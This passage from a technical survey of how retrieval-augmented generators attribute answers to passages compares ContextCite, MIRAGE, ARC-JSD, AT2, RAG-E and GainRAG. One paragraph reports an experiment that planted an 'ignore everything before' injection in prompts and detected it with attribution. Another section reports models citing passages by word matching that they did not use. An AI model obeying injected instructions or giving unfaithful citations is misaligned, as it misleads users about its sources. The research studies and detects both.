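B also gets 0.40, and the two values add up to the full effect of 0.80. But each passage would also get 0.40 if the generator needed both. Shapley values divide the credit correctly, but they don't show whether two passages are interchangeable or both essential. A researcher has to check the individual runs to find out.

The number of runs is a bigger problem. An exact calculation needs one run for every subset of passages, or 2^k runs for k passages. Five passages take 32 runs, ten take 1,024 and twenty take over a million. Researchers therefore estimate the values from a sample of subsets, as Randl and colleagues do with at most ten subsets per passage. Exact values are infeasible when attributing an answer to single sentences, since a prompt can easily contain a hundred sentences.

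### Removing sentences at random

ContextCite, the method in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' paper, needs far fewer runs because it removes about half of the sentences at once. Each run keeps a random subset of the sentences and records the probability p of the fixed answer. The method converts p into log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), because probabilities stop at 0 and 1 and a linear model doesn't. After n runs, it fits a model that predicts the log-odds y from a list **v** of zeros and ones showing which sentences were present:

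$$\min_{\mathbf{w},\,b}\;\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(y_j-b-\mathbf{w}^\top\mathbf{v}_j\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i|w_i|$$

Each sentence's weight is its attribution score. The last term, the lasso penalty, pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. One of the paper's examples, about the weather in Antarctica, has 98 sentences, and 32 runs couldn't determine that many weights without the penalty. Using it assumes that few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found to be true of Llama-3-8B on news summaries and questions. They counted a sentence as relevant if removing it changed the answer's probability by at least a factor of two, and usually only a handful qualified.

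Random removal also works when passages are duplicates. In the Ubisoft example, some of the runs without passage A also lack B, and the probability drops sharply in those runs, so both passages get a positive weight. The fit is imperfect because a linear model adds up separate effects and can't represent the fact that either passage is enough. With all four combinations equally common and no penalty, the best linear model predicts a probability of 0.96 with both passages, 0.75 with one and 0.25 with neither. The true values are 0.90, 0.90 and 0.10.

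The ContextCite paper tests its method with Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini on up to 1,000 examples each from TyDi QA (questions about a Wikipedia article), HotpotQA (questions that need facts from several passages) and a set of news articles to summarize. One test removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how far the answer's log-probability fell. The other removed random sets of sentences and checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and average attention weights. Average attention came close on Llama-3-8B but did badly on Phi-3-mini. More runs, up to 256, improved ContextCite's scores further.

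### Starting from the words of the answer

Most words in an answer depend little on any passage. In "The game came from Ubisoft", the generator would probably have written "The" without any passages. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) introduced MIRAGE, which saves work by finding the words that do depend on the passages and tracing only those.

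It begins by running the fixed answer with all the passages and again with none. At each token it compares the two next-token distributions using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a one-sided relative of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. By default, it selects tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. Suppose it selects "Ubisoft". MIRAGE then looks up what the generator would have written at that point without the passages, for example "Activision", and computes how sensitive the choice between the two is to each passage token:

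$$a_j=\big\lVert\nabla_{\mathbf{e}_j}\big(p(\text{Ubisoft})-p(\text{Activision})\big)\big\rVert$$

Here **e**ⱼ is the generator's input vector for passage token j. A large gradient means a small change to this vector would shift the balance between the two names. MIRAGE keeps the three highest-scoring tokens, or the top 5%, and cites the passages that contain them.

The first step removes all the passages together, so duplicates can't mask each other's effects there. However, the thresholds are relative to the rest of the answer or prompt, so MIRAGE will usually find some "sensitive" words and some passage to cite even if the passages had little effect. Also, a gradient describes the effect of tiny changes, which may be quite different from the effect of deleting a whole passage.

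Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE with human judgments on 1,144 examples in Bengali, Finnish, Japanese, Russian and Telugu, using answers from a multilingual generator based on mT5. With the top-5% setting, MIRAGE agreed with the annotators 83.4% of the time. Agreement rose to 86.7% when the researchers instead used a fixed threshold tuned on 142 labelled examples. An 11-billion-parameter model that checks whether one text follows from another reached 84.2%, but only after machine translation into English.

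These figures measure agreement with annotators, who judged whether a passage supported the answer, whereas ContextCite's tests measure whether it influenced the generator. If the generator answered from memory while a supporting passage was in the prompt, a method that correctly reported no influence would lose points. High agreement shows that MIRAGE's citations look sensible to people, but it is weaker evidence that they identify what the generator used.

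### Measuring the whole distribution

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, returned to leave-one-out with a different measure. Their method, ARC-JSD, removes one sentence c at a time and adds up the Jensen-Shannon divergence over the answer's tokens:

$$\text{score}(c)=\sum_{j}\text{JSD}\big(p_\theta(\cdot\mid D,q,r_{1:j-1})\,\big\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid D\setminus\{c\},q,r_{1:j-1})\big)$$

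Ordinary leave-one-out uses only the probability of the token the generator wrote. The divergence also reflects changes in the probabilities of the alternative tokens. When Qwen2-1.5B answered "A mosquito has two wings", the token "two" contributed the most to the score.

But because the divergence doesn't measure which word gained probability, the score can't distinguish a sentence that made the answer more likely from one that made it less likely. Suppose one sentence raises the probability of "Ubisoft" from 0.6 to 0.9 and another, which names Electronic Arts, lowers it from 0.9 to 0.6. If those are the only two candidates, both sentences score 0.09 bits. Leave-one-out with log-probabilities would score the first at about 0.41 and the second at about −0.41.

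Li and colleagues tested two Qwen2 and two Gemma 2 models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on samples from TyDi QA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue, another set of questions that need several facts. They counted an attribution as correct if the dataset labels the highest-scoring sentence as evidence. On average, ARC-JSD was about 10.7% more accurate than the earlier methods they tried, including ContextCite and MIRAGE, and up to three times as fast. They later reported a similar advantage with Llama-3.1-8B and an 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

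This seems to conflict with Cohen-Wang and colleagues' finding that ContextCite did at least as well as leave-one-out, but the two groups used different generators and tests. Cohen-Wang and colleagues measured the effects of removing sentences, while Li and colleagues measured agreement with labelled evidence, which again tests support. On long prompts, 32 random removals may also be too few to identify the single best sentence.

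ARC-JSD also has the duplicate problem. One MuSiQue example asks for the birth date of the person who was in Ratata, a Swedish pop group. Answering it requires knowing that Mauro Scocco was in the band and that he was born on 11 September 1962. The sentence with the birth date scored 18.64, while the sentence that names him as the group's singer scored 0.11. The low score may be due to another sentence, which says that Scocco went solo after Ratata. With either of these two sentences missing, the generator could still use the other to connect him to the band.

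Duplicates also undermine a rule that Li and colleagues propose. If every sentence scores below 0.02 bits, they would flag the answer as weakly supported, because it probably came from memory or the passages were irrelevant. But if two passages contain the same fact, every sentence could score that low even when the answer depends entirely on those passages. The 0.02 threshold also may not apply to the published scores, which seem to be in some other unit. A token can contribute at most 1 bit, yet the paper gives a score of 41.86 for a sentence behind the four-word answer "Amos and Wilfrid Ayre".

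### Learning which attention heads to trust

The generator already computes attention weights, so using them as evidence would take the least extra computation. Averaging them over all heads works poorly for some models, as the Phi-3-mini results showed, because the average mixes useful heads with useless ones. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) illustrates this with a question about a football player's shortest field goal. While Phi-3.5-mini was writing its answer, one head in layer 19 attended to the three distances in the passage (27, 21 and 25 yards), and two other heads attended to apparently unrelated words.

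Their method, AT2, learns how much to rely on each head. If a(i) is the attention that head h in layer ℓ gives to source i (a sentence or a single token) while the generator writes the answer, the score is

$$\text{score}(i)=\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\theta_{\ell h}\,a_{\ell h}(i)$$

The researchers ran each of 2,000 training examples with 32 random removals, then adjusted the coefficients θ until the scores predicted how the removals affected the answer. ContextCite has to fit a new model for every answer, but AT2 uses the same coefficients for every answer from a given generator.

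The tests of AT2 used Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, with 400 examples from each of four datasets of questions and news summaries. AT2 predicted the effects of removing text about as well as ContextCite with many runs, even on the model for which average attention did badly. Coefficients learned from a general instruction dataset worked almost as well as those learned from the task itself. AT2 also worked on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, which writes out its reasoning before answering, and traced the final answer back to parts of that reasoning.

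AT2's scores predict how removing a passage would affect the answer. The removals made during training provide causal evidence about the training examples, but AT2 scores a new answer from attention alone, which is correlational evidence. A researcher who needs certainty about one answer can still remove the highest-scoring passages and check whether the answer changes.

The methods differ enormously in how much computation they need. The table shows what each method needs to attribute one answer to a prompt of 94 sentences, about the average in the MuSiQue test. A forward pass is one run of the generator over the prompt and answer. A backward pass computes gradients and takes more time and memory.

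| Method | Cost for one answer |
|---|---|
| Exact Shapley values | About 2 × 10²⁸ forward passes |
| Leave-one-out and ARC-JSD | 95 forward passes |
| ContextCite | 32 to 256 forward passes |
| MIRAGE | 2 forward passes and 1 backward pass per sensitive token |
| AT2 | Less than half the time of a forward pass, after about 64,000 passes of training |

Another way to save time is to do the leave-one-out runs with a smaller model. *AttriBoT* (2024) finds that the smaller this model is, the less its attributions match the generator's.

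### Citations the generator writes

A generator can also write its own citations by putting a passage number after each claim. This adds only a few tokens and requires no access to the model's internals. But the model generates these citations the same way it generates the rest of the text, so there is no guarantee that a citation identifies the passage that led to the claim.

Models without special training often fail to cite their sources. When Qi and colleagues prompted two 7-billion-parameter models to include citations in long answers, 54.5% of Zephyr's sentences and 62.4% of Llama 2's had none. The researchers then removed the written citations, ran MIRAGE on the same answers, and again used the checking model to measure how well the cited passages supported the answers. MIRAGE's citations had an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 45.6 for Zephyr and 27.6 for Llama 2,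 compared with 30.6 and 26.0 for the written ones.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, describe a failure that, unlike a wrong or missing citation, a careful reader can't see. Asked for the capital of Poland, a generator may produce "Warsaw" from memory, then search the prompt for a passage containing that word and cite it. They call this post-rationalization. The citation is wrong if the passage is only about Warsaw's nightlife, even though the answer is right. If the passage identifies Warsaw as the capital, the citation is correct, and the output is identical to that of a generator that used the passage. Wallat and colleagues therefore call a citation faithful only if the passage supports the claim and also had a causal effect on it.

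The researchers looked for post-rationalization in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG with citations. The model first answered questions from Natural Questions using five passages per question. The researchers then took a phrase that the model had supported with a citation, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different passage, where it supported nothing because it had no context. They then ran the question again. The new answer repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases, and in those cases they checked whether the model now cited the altered passage for it.

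| Passage that received the phrase | Share cited for it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| One the model had judged relevant but not cited | 57% |
| One the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The paper summarizes this as up to 57% of citations being unfaithful. The figure is the share of planted phrases that received a citation under the most favourable condition, so it doesn't estimate how many of Command R+'s ordinary citations are unfaithful.

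The experiment is good evidence that the model partly chooses citations by matching words. It is less certain that the model had answered from memory. A passage about penguins that ends in "Emperor penguin" may look like an answer to a question about the biggest penguin, so the planted phrase could have influenced the answer as well as the citation. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the extra text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that testing this would require examining the model's internal states.

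If removing the cited passage lowers the probability of "Warsaw" from 0.95 to 0.10, the generator depended on the passage. If the probability falls only to 0.90, the result is ambiguous, because the generator's memory can also supply the answer. The generator may not have used the passage at all, or it may have used it and relied on memory only after the passage was removed. Shapley values don't resolve this ambiguity, since they compare combinations of passages and memory is present in all of them. Changing the passage is more informative than deleting it. If replacing "Warsaw" with "London" in the passage changes the answer to "London", the generator used the passage, at least in its altered version.

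### Influence without support

Even a perfect measure of influence would not show that an answer is well founded. A generator may draw a false conclusion from a passage, and a contributive method should then give that passage a high score because it caused the error. In one of Qi and colleagues' examples, a passage described entering a code to stop an alarm that had gone off by accident. Zephyr cited the passage for the claim that entering the code *prevents* false alarms. The checking model accepted the citation, presumably because the two texts share so many words. MIRAGE attributed the sentence to no passage, which avoids a false citation but doesn't prove that the passage had no part in the mistake.

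Malicious text is the clearest example of text that influences an answer without supporting it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted instructions in the prompt, such as one telling the model to ignore everything it had read before, and applied ContextCite to the resulting answers. The planted text had the highest score more than 95% of the time. An attribution method that credited only text supporting the answer would have missed it, since an instruction to ignore other text isn't evidence for the answer.

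The two kinds of attribution work better together. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used ContextCite to find the sentences that most influenced Llama-3-8B's answers, then showed the model only those sentences and asked whether the answer followed from them. On 1,000 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, this check distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than when the model saw the full prompt. But the check can't catch an answer that follows from a false passage, such as "London" in the Poland example.

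## When the generator uses different passages from those ranked highest

Attribution estimates how much each passage contributed to an answer. Comparing these estimates with the retriever's scores shows whether the generator relied on the passages ranked highest. Randl and colleagues built a framework called RAG-E for this comparison. It traces the retriever's scores to individual words, estimates each passage's contribution to the answer, and measures how well those contributions agree with the retriever's scores.

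### Explaining both models

To analyze the retriever, RAG-E uses Integrated Gradients, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs. An ordinary gradient can mislead because it describes only the effect of tiny changes. Suppose a score depends on one input x as s = 1 − (1 − x)². As x rises from 0 to 1, so does the score, and x accounts for the whole increase. But the gradient at x = 1 is zero because the curve is flat there.

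Integrated Gradients starts from a baseline input that carries no information, moves to the real input in L small steps, and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\beta_i=(\mathbf{e}_i-\mathbf{e}_i^0)^\top\,\frac1L\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left.\frac{\partial s}{\partial \mathbf{e}_i}\right|_{\mathbf{e}^0+\frac{l}{L}(\mathbf{e}-\mathbf{e}^0)}$$

Here **e**ᵢ is the input vector of token i, and **e**ᵢ⁰ is its baseline. In the one-input example, four steps give x a credit of 0.75 and 100 steps give it 0.99. With enough steps, the credits of all the tokens add up to the difference between the real score and the baseline score. RAG-E uses 100 steps and explains the query and each passage separately.

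The result depends on the baseline. Randl and colleagues compared a vector of zeros with the retriever's own mask, padding and unknown-word tokens. They hid a passage's tokens one by one, first from most to least important and then in reverse, and measured the difference between the two orders in how the score changed. A random explanation scores about 0 on this test, and the theoretical maximum is 1. The unknown-word token scored highest, at 0.50 for Dragon+ and 0.73 for Arctic Embed 2, a larger retriever from Snowflake. The padding token, which the inventors of Integrated Gradients suggested, scored 0.41 and 0.67. A word's credit in RAG-E is therefore what it adds compared with an unknown word in the same place.

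Nouns and proper nouns made up over 70% of the most credited 30% of tokens for Arctic Embed 2, and about half for Dragon+. On TREC CAsT, a conversational search benchmark, the more heavily credited half of the passages' tokens included 65% of the query's tokens for Arctic Embed 2 and 78% for Dragon+. This fits the literal matching that other studies found in dense retrievers.

For example, when asked who wrote "And did those feet in ancient time", a poem by William Blake, Arctic Embed 2 returned passages about two pharaohs and one about football. The pharaoh passages cite a book with "Ancient Times" in its title, and the football passage cites an article called "Best Feet Forward".

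For the generator, RAG-E estimates Shapley values. The usual shortcut, KernelSHAP, fits a linear model to a sample of passage combinations, much as ContextCite does with sentences, but its estimates are unstable. RAG-E's variant draws many smaller samples from the same pool of runs, typically 200, fits a model to each and averages them. It also pairs each combination with the passages it leaves out, so a run with passages 1 and 2 out of five is paired with a run with passages 3, 4 and 5. Neither change requires extra runs of the generator.

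Exact Shapley values can be computed for five passages, and the averaged estimates were significantly closer to them than KernelSHAP's were. But the averaged estimates were no better at predicting the effect of removing passages. On a version of the hiding test for passages, KernelSHAP and the new variant both scored 0.71 with 20 runs, and exact Shapley values scored 0.72. ContextCite and MIRAGE scored only 0.38 and 0.25, but the test judged each answer token separately, and the researchers had applied those two methods to the answer as a whole.

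### A measure of agreement

The Weighted Attribution-Relevance Gap (WARG) first separates the passages the generator used from the rest. With n passages, it counts a passage as used if its share of the credit exceeds 1.5/n, which is 1.5 times an equal share. A sharp cut-off makes sense because a passage's share tends to be either large or small. In four examples that Randl and colleagues examined closely, relevant passages had shares of 33% to 45%, and no other passage had more than 15%.

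WARG then takes the difference between the retriever's scores for the used passages and its scores for the others, and divides it by the largest difference possible. If only passage i counts as used, s is the retriever's score, and passage 1 has the highest score, the calculation is

$$\text{WARG}=\frac{s_i-\text{mean}_{j\neq i}(s_j)}{s_1-\text{mean}_{j\neq 1}(s_j)}$$

Take five passages with these values:

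| Passage | Retriever score | Generator share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.05 |

The threshold is 1.5/5 = 0.30, and only the third passage exceeds it. Its retriever score is 0.6 and the other four average 0.65, so the difference is −0.05. If the generator had used the first passage instead, the difference would have been 0.9 − 0.575 = 0.325. WARG is therefore −0.05 / 0.325, or about −0.15. A value of 1 means the generator used the passages the retriever ranked highest, while a value below zero means the passages it used scored lower on average than those it did not use.

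An ordinary rank correlation would be a worse measure here. For the values in the table it is exactly 0. If one percentage point of credit moves from the fourth passage to the first, it jumps to 0.3, although the generator still depends almost entirely on the third passage. WARG doesn't change. (The first version of the study, from January 2026, used the same name for a different formula based on the overlap of two ranked lists, in which a high value meant disagreement.)

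### How often the two disagree

Randl and colleagues paired the two retrievers with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and a Qwen model as generators. The queries came from TREC CAsT, PopQA (short factual questions) and QAMPARI (questions with many correct answers). They arranged the passages in the prompt in four ways: in the retriever's order, with the top-ranked passages followed by random ones, with the random ones first, and shuffled.

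The retriever's top-ranked passage counted as largely ignored if it was not among the three passages that contributed most to the answer. This happened in 16.0% to 77.5% of queries, depending on the setting. The passage that contributed most was outside the retriever's top three in 15.0% to 83.0% of queries.

The upper ends of these ranges are alarming. With ten passages in the prompt, two unrelated rankings would produce each kind of disagreement 70% of the time, so in the worst settings the retriever's ranking did not predict which passages the generator would use. The lower ends are far below chance, so any single figure for "RAG systems" is close to meaningless.

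The researchers call the two kinds of disagreement "wasted retrieval" and "noise distraction". Both names imply that the retriever was right and the generator wrong, but often the reverse is true. In the Blake example, Qwen correctly ignored the top-ranked passage, replied that none of the passages had the answer, and then named Blake from memory. Arctic Embed 2's top passage was relevant for 84.5% of PopQA queries, 72.3% of TREC CAsT queries and 65.0% of QAMPARI queries, so a generator would be right to ignore 15.5% to 35% of top-ranked passages, depending on the dataset. That could account for most of the disagreement at the low end of the range, but not for a disagreement rate of 77.5%.

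If a QAMPARI question has ten correct answers spread over several passages, the generator should use all of those passages, and there is no reason for the top-ranked one to contribute the most.

Duplicates also distort the figures. Suppose six of ten passages state the same fact and together earn 80% of the credit. Each gets about 13%, and tiny differences determine which three get the most. If the top-ranked passage is one of the six, it has an even chance of being counted as ignored, even though the generator used its content. WARG is also unreliable here, because 13% is below its 15% threshold.

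The January version of the study tested this on a collection of food-safety documents with many near-copies. Removing the near-copies reduced the share of queries with an ignored top passage from 66.7% to 64.7% for Gemma and from 53.4% to 48.9% for Llama. But the share in which the most-used passage was ranked low rose from 65.9% to 71.4% for Gemma and from 48.1% to 49.6% for Llama. The test had only 133 queries, so each change amounts to just a few queries. Near-copies evidently weren't the main cause of disagreement in that collection.

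Agreement goes together with correctness. Correct answers were more than twice as likely as wrong ones to have a WARG above 0.5 on PopQA, and more than four times as likely on QAMPARI. Good retrieval could produce both agreement and correctness, because when the retriever puts a clear, relevant passage first, the generator will probably use it and will probably be right. The correlation therefore doesn't show that raising WARG would improve answers. Randl and colleagues' printed examples include a wrong answer with a perfect WARG of 1.000 and a right answer with 0.477.

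### Does the order in the prompt matter?

A generator might also favour a passage because of its position. The best-known evidence is *Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2024), which moved a single relevant passage around a prompt of otherwise irrelevant ones and found that accuracy was highest when the relevant passage came at the beginning or end. Much advice about ordering passages still relies on that result, but the models tested are several generations old.

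Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 passages, 500 questions per language and newer models. They placed the relevant passage at five positions and reported the gap between the best and worst results. In English the gap was 6.8 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4 and 2.1 for GPT-5.2, all without extended reasoning. Some of each gap is noise, because the best of five measurements will beat the worst even if position has no effect. In Arabic the gap for DeepSeek-V4 was 6.2 points, so position still matters in some cases.

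The order of passages also still matters for questions about images. *BERAG* (2026) found that Qwen3-VL did much better when the right passage was among the first four of 20, and *Lost at the End* (2026) also reports a bias towards early passages in such systems.

RAG-E's attributions show little sign of position bias. When the passages were in the retriever's order, the first ones received higher attributions in all three generators. After shuffling, the attributions were spread evenly across positions, even though the prompt described the passages as ranked from most to least relevant. This suggests that the generators had relied on the early passages for their content. However, the January version reported that Llama still favoured the first passages after shuffling, on partly different data. The passages in the newer experiments averaged 50 to 90 words, so ten of them fill a page or two.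 Randl and colleagues suspect that such prompts are too short for position to matter, and the result may not apply to prompts with tens of thousands of words.

Testing one relevant passage among irrelevant ones is also unlike real retrieval, where several passages may be relevant and others may be misleading. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, compared the two situations. To measure how misleading a passage is, they showed it to a generator with the instruction to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if it didn't contain the answer:

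$$\text{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage without the answer should score near 0 on this "distracting effect". The researchers called such a passage a hard distractor if it scored above 0.8 and a weak one if below 0.2. They then gave Qwen 2.5 7B five passages, one of them relevant, and varied their positions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over questions from PopQA, Natural Questions and TriviaQA.

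| Position of the relevant passage | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only weak distractors | 80.8 | 79.0 | 79.2 | 79.9 | 82.7 |
| Hard distractor third | 75.1 | 73.8 | – | 72.4 | 76.7 |
| Hard distractor fifth | 72.9 | 71.5 | 71.6 | 73.2 | – |

The first row shows the familiar dip in the middle, but of less than 4 points. A single hard distractor lowers the score by about 6 points in third place and by over 7 in fifth place, next to the question. Position therefore affects harmful passages in the same way as helpful ones, and it matters less than the passages' content.

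The order of the top five passages from a real search hardly affected accuracy. Cuconasu and colleagues compared the retriever's order, the reverse order, random shuffling, and two arrangements based on the positions each generator had favoured in the controlled test. Accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 75.5% for Llama 3.3 70B, and from 68.5% in the retriever's order to 71.7% in the best arrangement for Qwen. No arrangement differed significantly from shuffling for any of the four generators or four search methods.

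They attribute this to retrievers putting relevant passages and hard distractors in the same top positions. Over 60% of queries had at least one hard distractor among the top ten passages from dense retrieval, and better retrievers returned *more* distracting passages. Moving the top passages to a favoured position therefore both helps and harms. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation. If a prompt contains three relevant passages in different places, at least one is likely to be in a good position whatever the order.

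### Following a fault through the system

Disagreement between retriever and generator is only one way a system can lose the right evidence. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Muthyam (2026) followed the same 500 questions through every stage in 56 runs with different settings. The retriever was MiniLM, a small encoder, and the generator was FLAN-T5-base, a small and fairly old model.

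Muthyam lost some evidence before the search began by cutting the source texts into fixed-length passages and discarding fragments of 20 tokens or fewer. With 80-token passages, 23 of the 500 questions became unanswerable because their answers were in discarded fragments or split between two passages. With 140-token passages, only 3 became unanswerable.

Retrieving more passages then helped the search but eventually hurt the answers. These are averages over all passage lengths:

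| Passages retrieved | Correct source found | Answer present in prompt | F1 of the generated answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 72.6% | 69.9% | 0.510 |
| 3 | 77.8% | 74.9% | 0.540 |
| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 0.474 |
| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 0.426 |

In the most extreme case, which used 120-token passages, going from three to five passages raised the share of prompts containing the answer from 76.6% to 81.8%, while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 49.6% to 19.6%.

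Muthyam suggests that extra passages diluted the generator's attention or that the length limit cut off part of the input. The second explanation is better supported. The system truncated its input at 512 tokens, and the average input with five passages was already 470. The question came after the passages, so if the cut was at the end, the generator may sometimes have received no question. Dilution also fits poorly with the results for 140-token passages, where F1 rose from 0.322 with four passages to 0.524 with five, because a fifth passage should have lowered the score if irrelevant text were the problem. The drop may therefore be due more to this system's token limit than to how generators handle extra evidence.

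A cleaner experiment replaced retrieved passages with random ones. As the chance of replacement rose from 10% to 30%, the share of questions with the correct source fell from 71.1% to 56.1%, and F1 fell from 0.548 to 0.442. Random passages are less harmful than real retrieval errors, though, because the wrong passages a real retriever returns tend to resemble the query and are more likely to produce a wrong answer.

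### Fitting retrieval to the generator

If similarity to the query is a poor guide to what the generator can use, the retrieval step can be trained on the generator's results. Lewis and colleagues' 2020 design did this for the query encoder. *Bridging the Semantic-Utility Gap in Multimodal RAG via Generator-in-the-Loop Alignment* (2026) describes several successors. Atlas trains the retriever and generator together. REPLUG keeps the generator fixed and trains the retriever on how much each passage raises the probability of the correct text. BGM trains a third model between the retriever and generator to adjust the selection of passages, leaving the other two unchanged.

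Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GainRAG*, also put a model between the retriever and the generator, after first measuring the mismatch between the two. For questions from HotpotQA and a similar dataset, 2WikiMultiHopQA, they retrieved 100 passages and gave them to the generator one at a time. The generator was wrong nearly half the time even when the passage contained the correct answer. When the generator was right, the passage usually did not contain the answer.

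Jiang and colleagues take the second finding as evidence that passages can help indirectly, through hints. A more ordinary explanation is that the model answers from memory. Llama 3 8B answered 22% of the HotpotQA questions and 27% of the 2WikiMultiHopQA questions correctly with no passage at all. It can answer these questions correctly whichever of the 100 passages it is given, and most of those passages won't contain the answer.

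Their measure of a passage's usefulness, which they call gain, tries to correct for memory. It adjusts the generator's probability for each token a_t of the correct answer, given passage c and query q, by comparing it with the probability without the passage:

$$\tilde p(a_t)\;\propto\; p(a_t\mid q,c)\left(\frac{p(a_t\mid q,c)}{p(a_t\mid q)}\right)^{\alpha},\qquad M=\exp\!\Big(-\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\log\tilde p(a_t)\Big)$$

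The researchers set α to 0.5. M is a perplexity, so lower is better and 1 is perfect. In the earlier example, one passage raised the probability of "Ubisoft" from 0.1 to 0.9, and the other raised that of "Warsaw" from 0.9 to 0.95. Ordinary perplexity ranks the Warsaw passage as better, at 1.05 against 1.11, although that passage hardly helped. If each question has only two candidate answers, the adjusted values are about 1.01 for the Ubisoft passage and 1.04 for the Warsaw passage, so the Ubisoft passage correctly ranks first.

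In use, passages compete to answer the same question, and the correction then has less effect because they all compete with the same memory. With two candidate answers of one token each, the correction can't change their order. It can do so only with more candidates or longer answers.

Computing M requires the correct answer, which a working system doesn't have. Jiang and colleagues therefore computed M for about 10,000 training questions and trained a small reranking model, the selector, to predict it from the query and passage. The selector then picks one passage from 101 candidates. Contriever retrieves 100 of them, and the generator writes the other from memory in case none of the retrieved passages helps.

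The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 8B's responses that contained the correct answer. GenRead is an earlier method in which the generator writes a passage from memory and answers from that instead of from retrieved passages.

| Dataset | No passage | GenRead | Standard RAG | Ordinary reranker | GainRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 22.4 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 35.8 | 39.6 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.8 | 30.6 | 23.4 | 24.2 | 31.4 |
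| WebQuestions | 44.4 | 47.7 | 35.0 | 37.5 | 42.5 |
| Natural Questions | 31.3 | 38.5 | 38.1 | 30.9 | 42.0 |
| TriviaQA | 60.2 | 64.2 | 62.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| SQuAD | 18.5 | 21.1 | 29.5 | 29.4 | 34.7 |

GainRAG beat standard RAG and the ordinary reranker on all six datasets, which is good evidence that training on the generator's results improves selection. It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from better use of *retrieved* text. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, standard RAG did worse than using no passage, and GainRAG was less than a point ahead of GenRead, so the passage written from memory could account for nearly all of the gain. On WebQuestions, GenRead beat GainRAG by five points. The results on HotpotQA and SQuAD are better evidence for the selector, because GainRAG was well ahead of both GenRead and standard RAG on those datasets.

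## How retrieved text travels through the model into the answer

Selecting a good passage puts the answer in the prompt, but the generator still has to move it from the passage to the last position, where it produces the first word of its answer. When a generator answers from memory, as in Geva and colleagues' knockout experiments, the last position depends heavily on the subject's name in the question. A passage that states the answer provides a second source, and in 2024 researchers began to test how much the generator still relies on the subject's name when it has such a passage.

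### The shortcut claim

Wadhwa, Seetharaman and colleagues (2024), in *From RAGs to rich parameters*, gave Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Phi-2 (2.7 billion) 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as "Eavan Boland was born in". Instead of retrieving text, they had GPT-4 write five segments of about 20 words on each subject. The answer, here "Dublin", appeared once, in the first segment.

One of their tools was causal tracing, a form of activation patching. The researchers add random noise to the input vectors of chosen words, which lowers the probability of the right answer y. They then put back one internal value from the clean run and measure how much of the probability returns, which they call the indirect effect:

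$$\text{IE}=P_{\text{restored}}(y)-P_{\text{corrupted}}(y)$$

If noise cuts the probability of "Dublin" to 0.05 and restoring one value raises it to 0.25, that value has an effect of 0.20. Wadhwa and colleagues restored the output of feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject's name, a location known to be important for recall from memory. Across 50 prompts, the average effect in Llama 2 was 0.2 without retrieved passages and 0.0375 with them. The drop in Phi-2 was similar.

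They also measured how much information attention carries to the last position. With passages in the prompt, the contribution from the subject in the question fell from 9.0 to 5.6 in Llama 2 and from 72.6 to 10.7 in Phi-2. The answer word in the passage contributed more, at 7.1 in Llama 2 and 20.9 in Phi-2. Finally, they used attention knockout to stop the last position from attending to certain words. The table shows how far the answer's probability fell.

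| Words hidden from the last position | Llama 2 | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Subject in the question, no passages in the prompt | 95% | almost 60% |
| Subject in the question, passages in the prompt | under 5% | under 5% |
| Answer word in the passages | 20% | 25% |

Wadhwa and colleagues conclude that generators take a "shortcut", reading the answer from the passages and making minimal use of memory. A short paper from the same group, *Quantifying reliance on external information over parametric knowledge during Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ghosh, Seetharaman and colleagues, 2024), makes the same claim with different numbers. It reports that the causal-tracing effect fell about tenfold in Llama 2 and 35-fold in Phi-2, whereas Wadhwa and colleagues report a fivefold drop. It also gives 20% and 25% as the results of hiding the subject *without* passages. The two papers agree on the direction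 of the effects, but the exact sizes aren't reliable.

### Does a small effect mean that memory is idle?

When the researchers hid the subject in the question, the passage still contained "Dublin". The small drop therefore shows that the generator didn't need the route from the question's subject, but memory may still have contributed.

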